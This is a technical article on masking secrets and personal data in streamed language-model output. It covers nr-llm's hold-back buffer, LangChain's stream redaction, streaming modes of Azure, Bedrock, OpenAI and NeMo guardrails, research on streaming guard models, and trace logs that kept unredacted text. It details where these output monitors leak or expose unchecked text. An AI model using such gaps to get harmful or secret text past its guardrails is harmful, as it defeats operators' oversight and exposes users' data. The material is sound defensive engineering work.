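For text shown on the user's screen, the name has to be restored after output redaction, because otherwise the redactor would mask it again. One of the faults in pull request 24291 had a similar effect, because a LiteLLM function always masked the text it received, even when it was supposed to restore an answer. Truncation also has to come after restoration, because placeholders can be long. With its random suffix, a LiteLLM placeholder such as `<PHONE_NUMBER_1a2b3c4d-e29>` has 27 characters, more than the bank's entire 24-character notification.

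Tool calls need the opposite order, with the original values restored before the check. If an agent may send email only to approved addresses, the check must run on the address the tool will use, because a placeholder such as `<EMAIL_ADDRESS_1a2b>` can't be compared with the approved list. Bifrost doesn't restore redacted tool arguments in its runtime mode, and its documentation warns that redaction can change what a command does. In an example from Pydantic, its email rule matches `git@github.com` in a `git clone` command, and the redacted command no longer runs.

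Bifrost can also let people restore the original values when they read the log. In its reversible modes, logs and exported traces contain placeholders such as `[EMAIL-1]`, and only users with a special permission can reveal the originals in Bifrost's own logs. Bifrost stores the table of original values with the log entry, encrypts it if the operator has configured a key, and deletes it when the entry is deleted. It never sends the table to outside monitoring services.

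## Masking secrets in a live stream: the nr-llm hold-back buffer

Merging overlapping matches works because the redactor receives the whole text. In a streamed answer, it receives only what the model has written so far. The text arrives in chunks, often of one or a few tokens each, and the application forwards each chunk to the screen almost immediately. A 51-character API key rarely fits into one chunk, so a redactor that searches one chunk at a time gets `sk-ab`, then `cdef0`, and so on. No piece matches a rule, so the redactor lets them all through and the whole working key appears on the user's screen.

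aenv, a tool written in Go, has this limit. A version from July 2026 contains a writer that redacts each piece of output before forwarding it. Its documentation, pkg.go.dev's *redact* (2026), says callers should write complete records "because a secret split across multiple writes cannot be recognized". The writer searches for exact values that the program has registered beforehand, so it misses even a registered secret that arrives in two parts. This advice is workable for a log, since a program can assemble a line before writing it, but a chat application that waited for the complete answer would no longer be streaming.

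The alternative is to hold back the end of the text until it is certain not to contain an unfinished secret. A redactor that has the exact secret needs to hold back only a tail that matches the secret's beginning, which is usually no more than a character or two. Redactors for model output seldom have the exact secret. They have patterns that describe what keys look like, and must use them to work out how much to hold back.

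### Why streamed answers went unchecked

nr-llm is an extension for the TYPO3 content management system, made by the company Netresearch. It gives all the AI features of a website one shared connection to model providers. Netresearch develops it quickly, and by 2 December 2026 it had reached version 0.55.2. The company keeps a public record of each design decision, and three records dated 18 July 2026 show how the protection of streams came about.

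Netresearch's *ADR-085* (2026) introduced guardrails for complete answers. Each guardrail returns a verdict: allow the answer, redact it, ask the model again, send it to a person for approval, or deny it. One guardrail, active from the start, masks text shaped like a key or access token.

The guardrail originally ran after the cache, which stores answers so that a repeated request gets the same result. The user saw a masked key, but the cache kept the unmasked answer for 24 hours, possibly in storage that several systems share. A day later Netresearch moved the guardrail so that it runs before anything stores the answer.

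Streamed answers didn't go through this chain of steps. In PHP, the language TYPO3 is written in, a streaming function returns a generator, an object that produces text only when other code requests it. A guardrail in the ordinary chain would have no text to check because, as Netresearch explains, steps wrapped around a generator would run before the stream started.

Netresearch's *ADR-086* (2026) partly closed this gap by adding an audit. After a stream finishes, nr-llm joins the chunks, runs the guardrails on the result and logs a warning if any of them flags a problem. From the audit, an operator can tell which key to replace, but the user has already received the text containing it. The developers knowingly accepted this wrong-timing fault.

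The audit reads only the first 50,000 bytes of an answer, about 8,000 English words, to limit memory use. Netresearch justifies this cutoff by saying that a model repeating a secret "does so near where it was given". That may hold for a short exchange, but if an agent copies a long configuration file into its answer, a key late in the file could fall past the cutoff.

### How the buffer works

Netresearch's *ADR-088* (2026) added live masking and kept the audit running alongside it. In simplified form, and leaving out the handling of very long answers, the algorithm is this:

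```
raw  = ""
sent = 0
for each chunk:
    raw    = raw + chunk
    masked = redact(raw)
    stable = length of masked - 128
    if stable > sent:
        send masked from position sent to position stable
        sent = stable
at the end of the stream:
    send the rest of masked
```

The software keeps the model's original text in `raw` and redacts all of it again whenever a chunk arrives. It then sends any unsent masked text except the last 128 bytes. When the stream ends, no later text can complete a key, so the software sends those bytes too.

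The minimum buffer length depends on the rules. For example, the rule from the discussion of OpenClaw matches "sk-" followed by at least 20 letters or digits. (A Rust library on docs.rs uses the same pattern.) An unfinished key can reach 22 characters before the rule matches it, so the buffer must hold at least 22. With a buffer of 16, the first six characters, `sk-abc`, could leave before the 23rd arrived. The redactor would then mask the key in `raw`, but three secret characters would already be on the screen. A buffer of 128 bytes leaves ample room for this rule.

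Once the key reaches 23 characters, the redactor replaces it with `sk-***`. Further characters of the key lengthen `raw` but not the masked text, so `sk-***` stays at the end of the masked text, inside the buffer, until ordinary text follows the key. This works only because the software counts the 128 bytes in the masked text. If it counted them in `raw` and sent everything before that point, a long key would push its own beginning out of the buffer.

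The hold-back buffer keeps the text on the screen about twenty words behind the model, and an answer of up to 128 bytes appears all at once. For a model that writes 200 characters a second, the lag is about two thirds of a second. If an operator has no guardrail that can redact streams, nr-llm passes the chunks through without buffering them.

nr-llm activates any new guardrail it finds in its code, but masks streams only with guardrails that carry an extra label, `StreamRedactableInterface`. A custom redactor without this label would mask ordinary answers but not streamed ones, which only the audit would check. A developer who tests the redactor only on ordinary answers would not notice the problem.

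Because nr-llm measures the buffer in bytes, the buffer's edge can fall in the middle of a character. UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, stores plain English letters in one byte each, but "ü" takes two bytes and an emoji usually takes four or more. If the edge split the "ü" in "Zürich", the browser would receive half a character and might display a replacement symbol. The second, third and fourth bytes of a character have a form that no first byte has, so nr-llm can recognise them and step back to the start of the character before sending. It therefore holds back up to three bytes more than 128.

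### One key, three designs

Keeping the masked text, appending each new chunk and redacting the result can leak a key that is split across chunks. A developer might choose this design because redacting the whole answer again for every chunk looks wasteful. The table shows the text after redaction at each step when the model writes a sentence with a 37-character key, which arrives in three chunks.

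| Chunk that arrives | Each chunk redacted alone | Masked text redacted again | Raw text redacted afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Your key is sk-abcdef012` | `Your key is sk-abcdef012` | `Your key is sk-abcdef012` | `Your key is sk-abcdef012` |
| `3456789ghijklmn` | `3456789ghijklmn` | `Your key is sk-***` | `Your key is sk-***` |
| `opqrstuvwx. Keep it safe.` | `opqrstuvwx. Keep it safe.` | `Your key is sk-***opqrstuvwx. Keep it safe.` | `Your key is sk-***. Keep it safe.` |
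| Secret characters shown to the user | 34 of 34 | 10 of 34 | 0 of 34 |

Redacting each chunk alone never works here, because no chunk contains both the prefix and 20 characters after it.

Redacting the masked text again works until the second chunk, when 24 characters have followed the prefix and the rule replaces them, so the software no longer has the originals. When the third chunk arrives, "sk-" is followed by an asterisk, which is neither a letter nor a digit, so the rule doesn't match. The remaining ten characters have no prefix of their own and stay readable. A longer hold-back buffer would not help, because the buffer already contains masked text instead of the original.

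Redacting the raw text again avoids this because `raw` still contains the complete key. The rule matches from the prefix to the last character that has arrived, regardless of how the key is split across chunks.

A careless test can miss this fault. There are 630 ways to divide this 37-character key among three chunks. In 231 of them, fewer than 23 characters arrive before the last chunk, so the rule first matches when the key is complete and masks it correctly. The other 399 leak at least one character. A test can also miss the fault if the rule accepts any character up to the next space, because the rule then matches the asterisks together with whatever follows them.

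Starting from the raw text keeps old markers out of the input, but in a redactor with several rules, one rule can still match a marker that an earlier rule produced. Netresearch's *ADR-031* (2026) describes a harmless case from the company's shared collection of secret patterns. A key can follow the word "Bearer", which precedes an access token in web requests. The rule for OpenAI keys turned such text into `Bearer sk-***`, and the "Bearer" rule then matched `Bearer sk-` and produced `Bearer ******`. The "Bearer" rule now runs first.

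### The leak beyond 50 KB

Redacting the whole text again each time a chunk arrives takes a lot of computation for long answers. If an answer of 50,000 characters arrives four characters at a time, the redactor runs 12,500 times and reads about 312 million characters in total. Doubling the length of the answer quadruples the work, and the software also has to keep the whole answer in memory.

The first version of nr-llm had two limits that each looked reasonable for saving memory. When an answer passed 50 KB, nr-llm sent the text it had held back and let the rest of the stream through without redaction, so a key at byte 60,000 reached the user in full. The audit also stopped at 50,000 bytes, so it would not have recorded the leak.

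Netresearch fixed this on 19 July, a day after the date of the original decision, and reports no key that escaped this way. nr-llm now keeps only a window of recent raw text and discards the older part once it is finished. It also gathers new text into blocks before redacting the window again, so total work grows in proportion to the answer's length.

Discarding old text can split a key if the cut falls in the wrong place, so nr-llm tests each cut before making it. It redacts the text on each side of the cut separately, joins the results and compares them with the whole window redacted in one piece. If the two match, nr-llm drops the older part.

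This test alone is not enough, because it covers only text that has already arrived. Suppose the window ends with `sk-abcdef` and the software tries a cut after `sk-abc`. Neither the whole window nor either part contains a match, so the cut passes. The next chunk may then bring the rest of the key, but the redactor would have lost the key's beginning. The cut has to be far enough from the end that any key running across it would already be recognisable. nr-llm meets this condition by pruning only the settled front of the window.

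Doleschal and colleagues check in advance whether a pattern is safe to split in every possible document. nr-llm has the easier task of checking one cut in one text, which it can do by trying the cut. This takes only two extra redactions of a short window. A developer can also add a new rule without first proving anything about it, as long as the rule recognises a secret before the secret leaves the buffer.

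Sometimes no clean cut exists because one match fills the entire window. nr-llm then lets the window grow to 1 MB before dropping bytes from the middle of the match. The user may lose text, but no unmasked byte gets through. The old 50 KB limit kept all the text but could let secrets through unmasked. Harmless text rarely causes this loss. An encoded image can run to megabytes without a space, but if nothing in it matches a rule, any cut through its settled part is clean.

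The audit still stops at 50,000 bytes. A key at byte 60,000 now appears masked on screen but creates no audit log entry, so an operator who counts leaked keys from that log will undercount them. The operator may also never learn that the key has reached the model and needs replacing.

### Where the masking stops

Netresearch says part of a credential can still leak if it lies across the buffer's edge and its anchor, the fixed text by which a rule recognises it, is longer than 128 bytes. An example would be a web address with an extremely long parameter name before the secret value.

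Rules that cannot match until a secret ends are a more practical concern. Netresearch's collection includes a rule for passwords in web addresses of the form `https://user:password@host`, where nothing identifies the password until the "@" arrives. Suppose a 200-character password follows the 12 characters of `https://app:`. Just before the "@" arrives, nr-llm has sent the first 84 of the 212 characters, including 72 characters of the password. Few people choose passwords that long, but software sometimes puts long access tokens in the same place. A private key is worse still under a rule like OpenClaw's, which needs the closing line, because nr-llm would have sent all but the last 128 bytes of the key before that line was complete.

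A model can also reach its maximum answer length in the middle of a key. As in the OpenClaw examples, the fragment may be too short to match the redaction rule, and nr-llm then sends it when it empties the buffer. The buffer cannot prevent this, because even redacting the complete answer would miss the fragment. An operator can catch more of these fragments with a rule that requires fewer characters after the prefix.

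A rule can also fail while running, because regular-expression software stops if matching takes too many steps. Netresearch's *ADR-123* (2026) explains that the guardrails then keep the text and skip the failed rule, because losing a whole answer seems worse than missing one pattern. This choice is riskier in a stream. If the rule fails just as a key leaves the buffer, the key is sent, and a successful attempt at the next chunk comes too late. For a tool that lists a server's environment variables to the model, Netresearch instead withholds any value that it could not fully check.

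Verdicts other than "redact" have no effect on the live stream. If a guardrail decides to block an answer, the audit records the verdict, but most of the answer is usually on the user's screen by then and nobody can withdraw it. An operator who needs to block answers has to switch streaming off. Holding back a fixed number of bytes also suits only patterns with a known minimum length. A classifier that judges meaning has no such length to use. NVIDIA's guardrails, for example, check a stream with a sliding window of recent tokens.

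The position of a buffer in the stream matters as much as its size. According to Cisco AI Defense, DefenseClaw, in the mode that can block text, holds back the first 1,024 bytes of an answer and then scans again each time the text has grown by at least 500 characters. This catches a key near the start, but a key that begins and ends between two later scans can reach the screen before the second of them runs.

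Masking the stream protects only the copy that goes to the user. nr-llm used a separate redactor, with an older list of patterns, for text it wrote to its database. In a comparison with twelve kinds of secret, the guardrail masked eleven, and the database redactor missed seven of those eleven. Netresearch reports that a key the guardrail had removed from a prompt could still end up in the database. Both redactors have used the same list since 29 July. Monitoring tools can keep another copy, and OSV's *CVE 2026 41182* concerns traces that stored every streamed token unredacted.

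### Testing with random splits

Netresearch checks the buffer with a randomised test. Whatever the text and however the chunks divide it, the pieces that the user receives, joined together, must equal the redaction of the complete answer:

join(all pieces sent) = redact(complete raw text)

This condition covers many mistakes. If the software sends part of a key too early, the left side contains characters that the right side doesn't. The condition also fails if the software sends a passage twice, loses one or puts a marker in the wrong place. The developer doesn't have to work out the correct output for each case by hand, because the redactor computes it from the full text.

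Such a test has to insert complete keys, partial keys and adjacent keys into the texts it generates, because random letters almost never form a key. It would have missed the 50 KB leak unless some texts were longer than that and had a key near the end. The test runs faster if the limit is adjustable and set to a few hundred bytes during testing, so that short texts reach it too. For a single short key, random splits aren't necessary, since a computer can try all 630 ways to divide it into three chunks in well under a second.

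The equation still holds when the answer contains a secret that the redactor doesn't know, because both sides would contain it. It also holds for a program that keeps the entire answer until the end, so a separate test has to check that text leaves the buffer while the model is still writing.

### LangChain's in-stream redaction

LangChain, a widely used framework for building AI agents, added similar protection in 2026. LangChain's *PIIMiddleware* describes its component for personal data, which finds email addresses, card numbers, web addresses and two kinds of network address. Developers can add other patterns. The component can replace a match with a placeholder or a hash, mask part of it, or stop the run with an error.

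A check that runs after the model finishes its message protects the stored conversation, but not an application that displays the message as it arrives. Two changes addressed this. CodSpeed's *feat(langchain): register stream transformers on middleware* covers the first, which let components such as this check alter the stream. The second, number 37616, used this ability to redact personal data in transit.

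An agent's stream carries more than the text of its answers. LangChain redacts four kinds of content in it:

- the text that the model writes
- the arguments that the model passes to tools, both while they are arriving and when they are complete
- events from the tools themselves, including their inputs, outputs and error messages
- snapshots of the agent's state, which repeat the conversation so far

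If an agent writes an email to a customer, the customer's address may appear in all four. Masking only the visible answer would leave the address readable to any program that receives the rest of the stream, such as a panel showing the agent's progress.

LangChain redacts a copy of the agent's state for the snapshots and leaves the original unchanged. A separate setting controls whether the agent's own copy of a tool result is redacted. If only output redaction is on, the stream shows a masked address while the model still receives the real one.

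The change's commit history shows how many of these paths are easy to miss. CodSpeed's performance report *feat(langchain): redact streamed PII in flight on `PIIMiddleware`* lists nine commits that a developer made within about three hours, six of which corrected or extended the first attempt. The commit titles are short, so the consequences in this table are inferences from them, and none is a reported leak.

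| Later commit | What could have got out without it |
|---|---|
| Stop releasing text at each space | The first groups of a card number written with spaces |
| Redact events in the older format too | All personal data, for programs that still read that format |
| Search the whole accumulated text | A value that began before the part being searched |
| Close a bypass of the "block" setting | Text that should have stopped the run |
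| Search the tool calls stored with a message | An address that the agent gave to a tool |
| Hold back the end of growing tool arguments | The beginning of an address that was still arriving |

Releasing text at every space can leak card numbers, because people often write them in four groups of four digits. API keys avoid this problem because they contain no spaces. LangChain confirms a card number with a checksum that involves all the digits, so it cannot recognise the number until the last group arrives. By then, the program has already sent the first twelve digits. The remedy is to search the whole accumulated text, as nr-llm does by redacting the raw text afresh.

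The tool arguments needed separate handling because an event can repeat everything that has arrived so far. One event might contain `{"to": "jane.doe@exam` and the next `{"to": "jane.doe@example.com"`. A typical email rule matches only the second, because the first has no complete domain. The second event shows a placeholder, but anyone who kept the first has the person's name and most of the address. Holding back the end of each repeated copy prevents this.

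Email addresses also need a different buffer from keys. A filter can recognize a key by its prefix, but `jane.doe` could be ordinary text until the "@" arrives, and internet standards allow up to 64 characters before the "@". The buffer has to hold those characters and enough of the domain for the rule to match.

By default, LangChain redacts what users write but not the model's output, so developers must set `apply_to_output` to true for the stream redaction to work. The JavaScript version has a similar setting, which LangChain describes as a check on messages after the model call. Developers using that version should check that the stream itself is redacted before relying on the setting.

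## Showing an answer before it has been checked: streaming modes of commercial guardrails

A hold-back buffer can catch API keys, but not insults, dangerous instructions or unwanted financial advice, which have no fixed pattern. A guard model needs more text and more time to judge these, while the language model keeps writing. The product can hold new text back until the check has finished, or show it immediately and stop the answer if the check fails. Showing text first lets the user see it before its check has finished, which *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls an exposure window.

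### What the four products do

Four vendors' guides describe both checking text before showing it (the safe mode in the table) and showing it before checking (the fast mode). They are Microsoft's *Content filtering*, for Azure OpenAI, its hosted service for OpenAI's models; AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails; OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*; and NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, for the NeMo Guardrails library.

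| | Azure OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | OpenAI Guardrails | NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Safe mode, streamed | Safe mode, streamed | Safe mode, not streamed | Not streamed; fast mode once streaming is on |
| Text held back in the safe mode | A buffer of unstated size | One or more chunks | The whole answer | 200 tokens if streamed |
| Text a user may see before a verdict in the fast mode | About 1,000 characters | Everything sent before the scan finishes | Everything sent before a check fails | At least the current 200 tokens |
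| Masking of answers in the fast mode | Left to the application | Not supported | Too late for text already sent | Too late for text already sent |
| Advice for a late verdict | Redact the text or show safety information | None in the streaming guide | None; use the mode only where risk is low | The calling application must deal with it |

NeMo's defaults can mislead a developer. If an application with output checks tries to stream, the library stops with an error message that gives two options, setting `enabled` to true or giving up streaming. A second setting, `stream_first`, is true by default, so a developer who changes only `enabled` gets the fast mode, which shows text before checking it. To have text checked first, the developer also has to set `stream_first` to false.

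Developers may also choose a fast mode to solve a performance problem. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the popular programming toolkit AI SDK, cites user reports that switching Azure's filter from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter" fixes answers that arrive slowly and in big chunks. The text then flows smoothly because Azure no longer waits for the filter. Microsoft at first offered the mode only to customers it had approved, but a copy of its later guide, *Content streaming*, lists it as available to all.

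Bedrock's guardrails can mask sensitive information, but AWS warns that they don't support this in asynchronous mode. If a bank masks account numbers in its answers and a developer later switches to asynchronous mode for speed, the masking no longer works. AWS doesn't say whether such a request fails or goes through unmasked, so the bank should test it. A short hold-back buffer like nr-llm's can mask keys and card numbers in a fast stream without waiting for a guard model.

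Even the safe modes can let unchecked text through. If Azure's filter is down or can't finish in time, the service completes the request without filtering and puts an error object in the response. An application that must not show unchecked text has to look for that object.

NeMo's safe mode can let through the beginning of a violation. It checks 200 new tokens at a time, together with the last 50 from the previous chunk, so that the check covers sentences that span two chunks. But the user already has those 50 tokens, so if a forbidden passage begins near the end of one chunk and becomes recognisable only in the next, NeMo can block only the second part.

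### What an application has to do with a late verdict

Azure's fast mode streams text token by token, without filter results. Later messages contain only the filter's results and the positions of the characters they apply to, counted from the start of the prompt. The `check_offset` field gives the position up to which the filter has finished.

Microsoft publishes a real stream in which a user asked for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". One message reports characters 65 to 1,056 as safe in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). The next reports copyrighted text in the same range and ends the stream. By then the application had received about 990 characters, or some 160 words. It would have been wrong to treat the first message as clearance, because `check_offset` was still 65 in both messages, which meant that more results could follow for that text.

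In a second sample, from a harmless answer, the message announcing that the model has finished arrives before the last filter result, which covers the whole answer. A program that stops reading at that message would miss the last result, even if the filter had blocked the answer.

When NeMo blocks a response, it sends a JSON error object and ends the stream. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* says the objectionable text may already have reached the user by then, and that the caller is responsible for handling this. The same post says that checking chunk by chunk "ensures partial outputs don't expose unsafe content", which can be true only with `stream_first` off. NVIDIA's basic Python example prints each chunk as it arrives, so after a block it would leave the forbidden text on the screen and print the error after it.

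Portkey, a gateway to model providers, runs its output checks on a streamed answer only after the stream has ended, so the entire answer is exposed before it is checked. It then sends the check results as one more chunk. According to Portkey's *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions*, the gateway doesn't block the answer, retry it or switch to another model, as it can for answers that aren't streamed.

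Removing the text from the screen leaves other copies in place, such as the one in the conversation history. *BedrockGuardrailConfig*, from the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes a setting that redacts blocked content, and recommends saving the session after every message so that the stored copy is redacted immediately. Late detection can also have legal consequences. Microsoft promises to defend customers against some copyright claims over its models' output, but that promise may not cover text that the filter retroactively flags as protected material.

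### Drupal's guardrails

The AI module for Drupal, an open-source content management system, has its own guardrails. In *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time*, marcus_johansson explained that these guardrails could process only complete answers. If a guardrail's developer labelled it as unsuitable for streaming, the module collected the whole stream first, and the user waited as if there were no streaming. Without the label, the guardrail received the answer only after the user already had all of it.

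marcus_johansson proposed that each guardrail supply two patterns. Text would flow to the user until the first pattern matched. From there the module would hold it back until the second pattern matched or the stream ended, and the guardrail would then release, suppress or rewrite the held text. Everything outside the two patterns would stream without delay.

Drupal's *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* describes a streaming guardrail that replaces whatever the model writes between `[SENSITIVE]` and `[/SENSITIVE]`, such as internal notes that a developer has told the model to mark this way. If the closing marker never comes, the filter replaces the rest of the answer, which may remove harmless text but leaks nothing. If the model leaves out the opening marker, the notes reach the user unfiltered.

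The filter may leak part of a long sensitive section. When the held text exceeds 8,192 bytes, the filter sends its replacement message and resets its buffer. If it then waits for a new opening marker, the rest of the section will reach the user, much as text beyond 50 KB did in the first version of nr-llm. Drupal advises raising the limit for models that write very long sensitive sections. A developer can test for this leak by streaming a marked section of 10,000 bytes.

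The filter doesn't solve the problem that marcus_johansson first raised, a model that starts writing harmful content. Such content has no marker at the front, so the module has no pattern to match and can't detect when to start holding text back.

### How large the exposure window is

Suppose a guard model checks the stream every c tokens, the language model writes r tokens a second and each check takes d seconds. In the worst case, the forbidden passage begins with the first token of a new chunk. The user sees c tokens before the next check starts and another r × d while it runs. The number of tokens visible before the verdict is therefore at most

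c + r × d.

For c = 50, r = 80 and d = 0.3, this is 50 + 24 = 74 tokens, or about 55 English words. If the passage begins at a random place in the chunk, the average is about 49 tokens. The table below shows how the worst case changes with the settings.

| Tokens between checks (c) | Tokens per second (r) | Seconds per check (d) | Tokens visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 0.3 | 74 |
| 200 | 80 | 0.3 | 224 |
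| 1 | 80 | 0.3 | 25 |
| 50 | 320 | 0.3 | 146 |

Even when the guardrail checks after every token, 25 unchecked tokens are visible, because the model writes 24 more during the check. A faster language model exposes more unchecked tokens with the same guardrail. Azure's limit of about 1,000 characters is roughly 250 tokens, more than three times the figure in the first row.

More frequent checks also mean more calls to the guard model. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* points this out for a gateway whose buffer a developer might set to 50 tokens. With NeMo's defaults, a 1,000-token answer needs five checks, which process 1,200 tokens in total because they overlap. NVIDIA also gives a low-latency configuration with 50 new tokens and 20 old ones per check. The same answer then needs 20 checks but only 1,380 tokens, so the number of calls quadruples while the amount of text processed grows by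 15%.

The formula assumes that the guard model detects the violation in the first check that could catch it. Each check that misses it adds another c tokens, so one miss raises the window from 74 tokens to 124. The formula also assumes that checks keep pace with the stream. At 80 tokens a second, a new chunk of 50 is ready every 0.625 seconds. If checks run one at a time and each takes longer than that, the backlog and the window grow with every chunk.

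### Waiting against withdrawing

Vendors offer the fast mode because users notice the wait. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a small test of 20 requests to GPT-4o in which the first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. Most answers are harmless, so checking every answer before showing it mostly delays answers that didn't need to be blocked.

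NVIDIA's test compares the fast mode with waiting for the whole answer, but not with streaming that checks each chunk before showing it. With the figures above, the first 50 tokens take 0.625 seconds to write and 0.3 to check, so text appears about 0.9 seconds after the model begins writing. If the model continues to write during the checks, later chunks follow at its normal pace. With chunks of 200 tokens, the initial wait rises to 2.8 seconds. Much of the apparent delay from checking first therefore comes from large chunks.

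Suppose a service gives a million answers a day and one in a thousand breaks its rules. Checking the answers in 50-token chunks before showing them would make users wait about 257 hours a day in total. Showing them before checking would expose a thousand users to up to 74 tokens each of a rule-breaking answer. Which is worse depends on what those tokens contain.

Removing the text quickly does limit the damage. People read about four words a second, and 74 tokens appear in less than one second, so a user may have read only a handful of words before the application removes the text. But a user can read a card number or an insult at a glance, and a browser extension or a program that records the stream has the complete text. Removal also can't help once a voice assistant has spoken the words, and it happens only if someone has written the code for it.

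Microsoft recommends the safe mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the fast mode for internal development tools and creative writing. This is a sensible rule of thumb, though an internal tool that handles customers' data can also expose that data. Protecting personal data and credentials seems worth a one-second wait.

### Why whole-answer classifiers misjudge beginnings

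Checking more often helps only if the guard model can judge unfinished text, and most guard models were trained on complete answers. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier with 7 billion parameters on complete answers. Its macro F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms into one number out of 100, was 92.75 on complete answers but fell to 78.60 when it checked the growing text after each new token.

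False alarms caused the drop. The classifier passed 93% of harmless answers when it read them whole, but only 63% when it judged the partial text as it grew. In the second case, the share of harmful answers it caught rose from 92% to 98%.

One reason is that the classifier treats a fragment as if it were the complete answer. An answer may repeat a dangerous question before refusing it, so the beginning alone looks worse than the whole. Another reason is the number of checks. If each check had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, 400 checks would stop about a third of all harmless answers. Real checks on overlapping text aren't independent, but each additional check can still raise a false alarm.

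Training only on complete answers can also make a guard model too slow to catch unsafe ones. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one version of their guard model on complete answers only and another on both complete and partial answers. On one public benchmark, the first version caught 61% of unsafe answers within two sentences and the second caught 89%. An answer may start acceptably and become harmful later. In an example from Li and colleagues, the model first explains that poaching is illegal and damaging, then writes "However" and offers a guide to it.

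Labelling every partial answer with the verdict on the finished answer would be easy, but as Kavumba and colleagues point out, it would mark openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they started an unsafe answer. Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem either. Yu and colleagues trained models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on the same partial answers, and on their own benchmark all of them caught just under 90% of unsafe answers within two sentences. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, caught 31%.

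### Research that shrinks the window

Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor, which scores each token as it arrives and stops the answer once it has counted k harmful tokens. They trained it on about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers with a label for every word. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and software then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful. During training, a second component judged the complete answer, and a penalty applied when it judged the answer harmful but the token scores did not indicate harm. As a result, the token scores carry some information about how such answers tend to continue. The second component is needed only during training.

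The 7-billion-parameter version reached a macro F1 of 97.45, higher than the whole-answer classifier of the same size. On average, the monitor had processed 18% of a harmful answer before stopping it. Harmful answers in the dataset are about 415 words long, so in a fast mode the user would already have seen about 75 words. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of stopped answers that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%. The test answers came from the same collection as the training answers, so the monitor may do worse on answers from other sources.

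StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues presented in April 2026, tries to forecast harm before it appears in the text. Its score for a beginning is an estimate of

the average harmfulness of the answers that are likely to follow from it.

To produce the training targets, the researchers had four language models each continue every selected beginning four times. An existing guard model scored each of the 16 completed answers between 0 and 1, and the average became the target. If 12 continuations scored 1 and four scored 0, StreamGuard would learn to output 0.75 for that beginning. An opening like "The" gets a low target because most of its continuations are harmless. In use, StreamGuard outputs its estimate directly, without generating continuations.

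The 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe answers in time, meaning before the end of the sentence in which the harm begins, and missed 4.9%. A user could still see most of that sentence. A competing model, which looks for the point where an answer has already become unsafe, flagged 89.9% in time and missed 7.9%. The harm began in the first sentence in 91% of the test answers, so we can learn little from this test about harm that appears late. StreamGuard raised false alarms on 4.5% of harmless answers chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones. Training it on the most harmful continuation instead of the average increased the share caught in time to 95.1%, but also increased false alarms to 6.8%.

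The guard models in this comparison needed between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. With a check after every token and a model that writes 80 tokens a second, c + r × d is less than two tokens. The computing delay adds very little, and nearly all the harmful text the user sees is text that the guard model has checked but not yet flagged.

SentGuard, from June 2026, closes the timing gap by showing only text that has passed a check. It groups tokens into sentences or parts of sentences and checks one while the language model writes the next. Yu and colleagues simulated this with answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces and checks that took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the language model for each check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. Checking in parallel added 36 milliseconds in total at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, because each piece took longer to write than the previous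 one took to check. At 320 tokens a second, the checks fell slightly behind and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences. When it flags an answer at the second sentence, the user has already seen the first, because SentGuard had classified it as safe. The remaining leak is therefore a detection error, which reordering the steps cannot remove.

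SentGuard also wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers. At that rate, in the service with a million answers a day, of which a thousand are unsafe, it would stop about 74,000 harmless answers to catch 905 unsafe ones within two sentences. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms, because some of these benchmarks contain harmless answers chosen to look suspicious. An operator can measure the rate by running the guard model on real answers before letting it stop any.

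## Traces that stored what redaction removed: LangSmith and LiteLLM

Stopping a stream takes the text off the user's screen, but the application's monitoring software may already have saved it. Developers keep traces because they can rarely explain a bad answer without seeing the prompt, retrieved documents and tool results behind it. These texts are also the most likely to contain customers' data and working keys. In March and April 2026, LangSmith and LiteLLM, both widely used, disclosed that their logs or traces could contain text that should have been kept out.

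### LangSmith's hidden outputs

LangSmith, from the company behind LangChain, stores and displays traces. A client library in the application records each step, such as a model call, as a "run" and uploads it. According to LangChain's *Prevent logging of sensitive data in traces*, a developer can set `hide_outputs` (`hideOutputs` in JavaScript) to empty a run's output, or supply a function that masks parts of it. A matching option covers inputs.

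For streamed answers, hiding the output left a second copy readable. NVD's *CVE-2026-41182 Detail*, an entry of 22 April 2026 in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that the library also saved each chunk as a separate event, and that the masking code never processed events. If the bank with the refund message had hidden both inputs and outputs, a stored run would have looked roughly like this:

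```
run_type: llm
inputs:   {}
outputs:  {}
events:
    new_token  09:14:02.110  "Refund to"
    new_token  09:14:02.135  " account 4417"
    new_token  09:14:02.160  "2290"
    new_token  09:14:02.185  " approved"
```

Anyone with access to the trace could join the four pieces and read the account number.

An older version of LangSmith's Python library shows how the extra copy came about:

1. The library receives a chunk from the model.
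2. It saves the chunk and the time as a `new_token` event.
3. It adds the chunk to a list and passes it on to the application.
4. When the stream ends, it builds the complete answer from the list and stores it in `outputs`.
5. Before uploading the run, it masks `inputs` and `outputs` and copies `events` unchanged.

Masking came before the upload, which is the right order. The fault was one of wrong coverage, because by step 5 the run contained the answer twice and the masking code cleaned only one copy.

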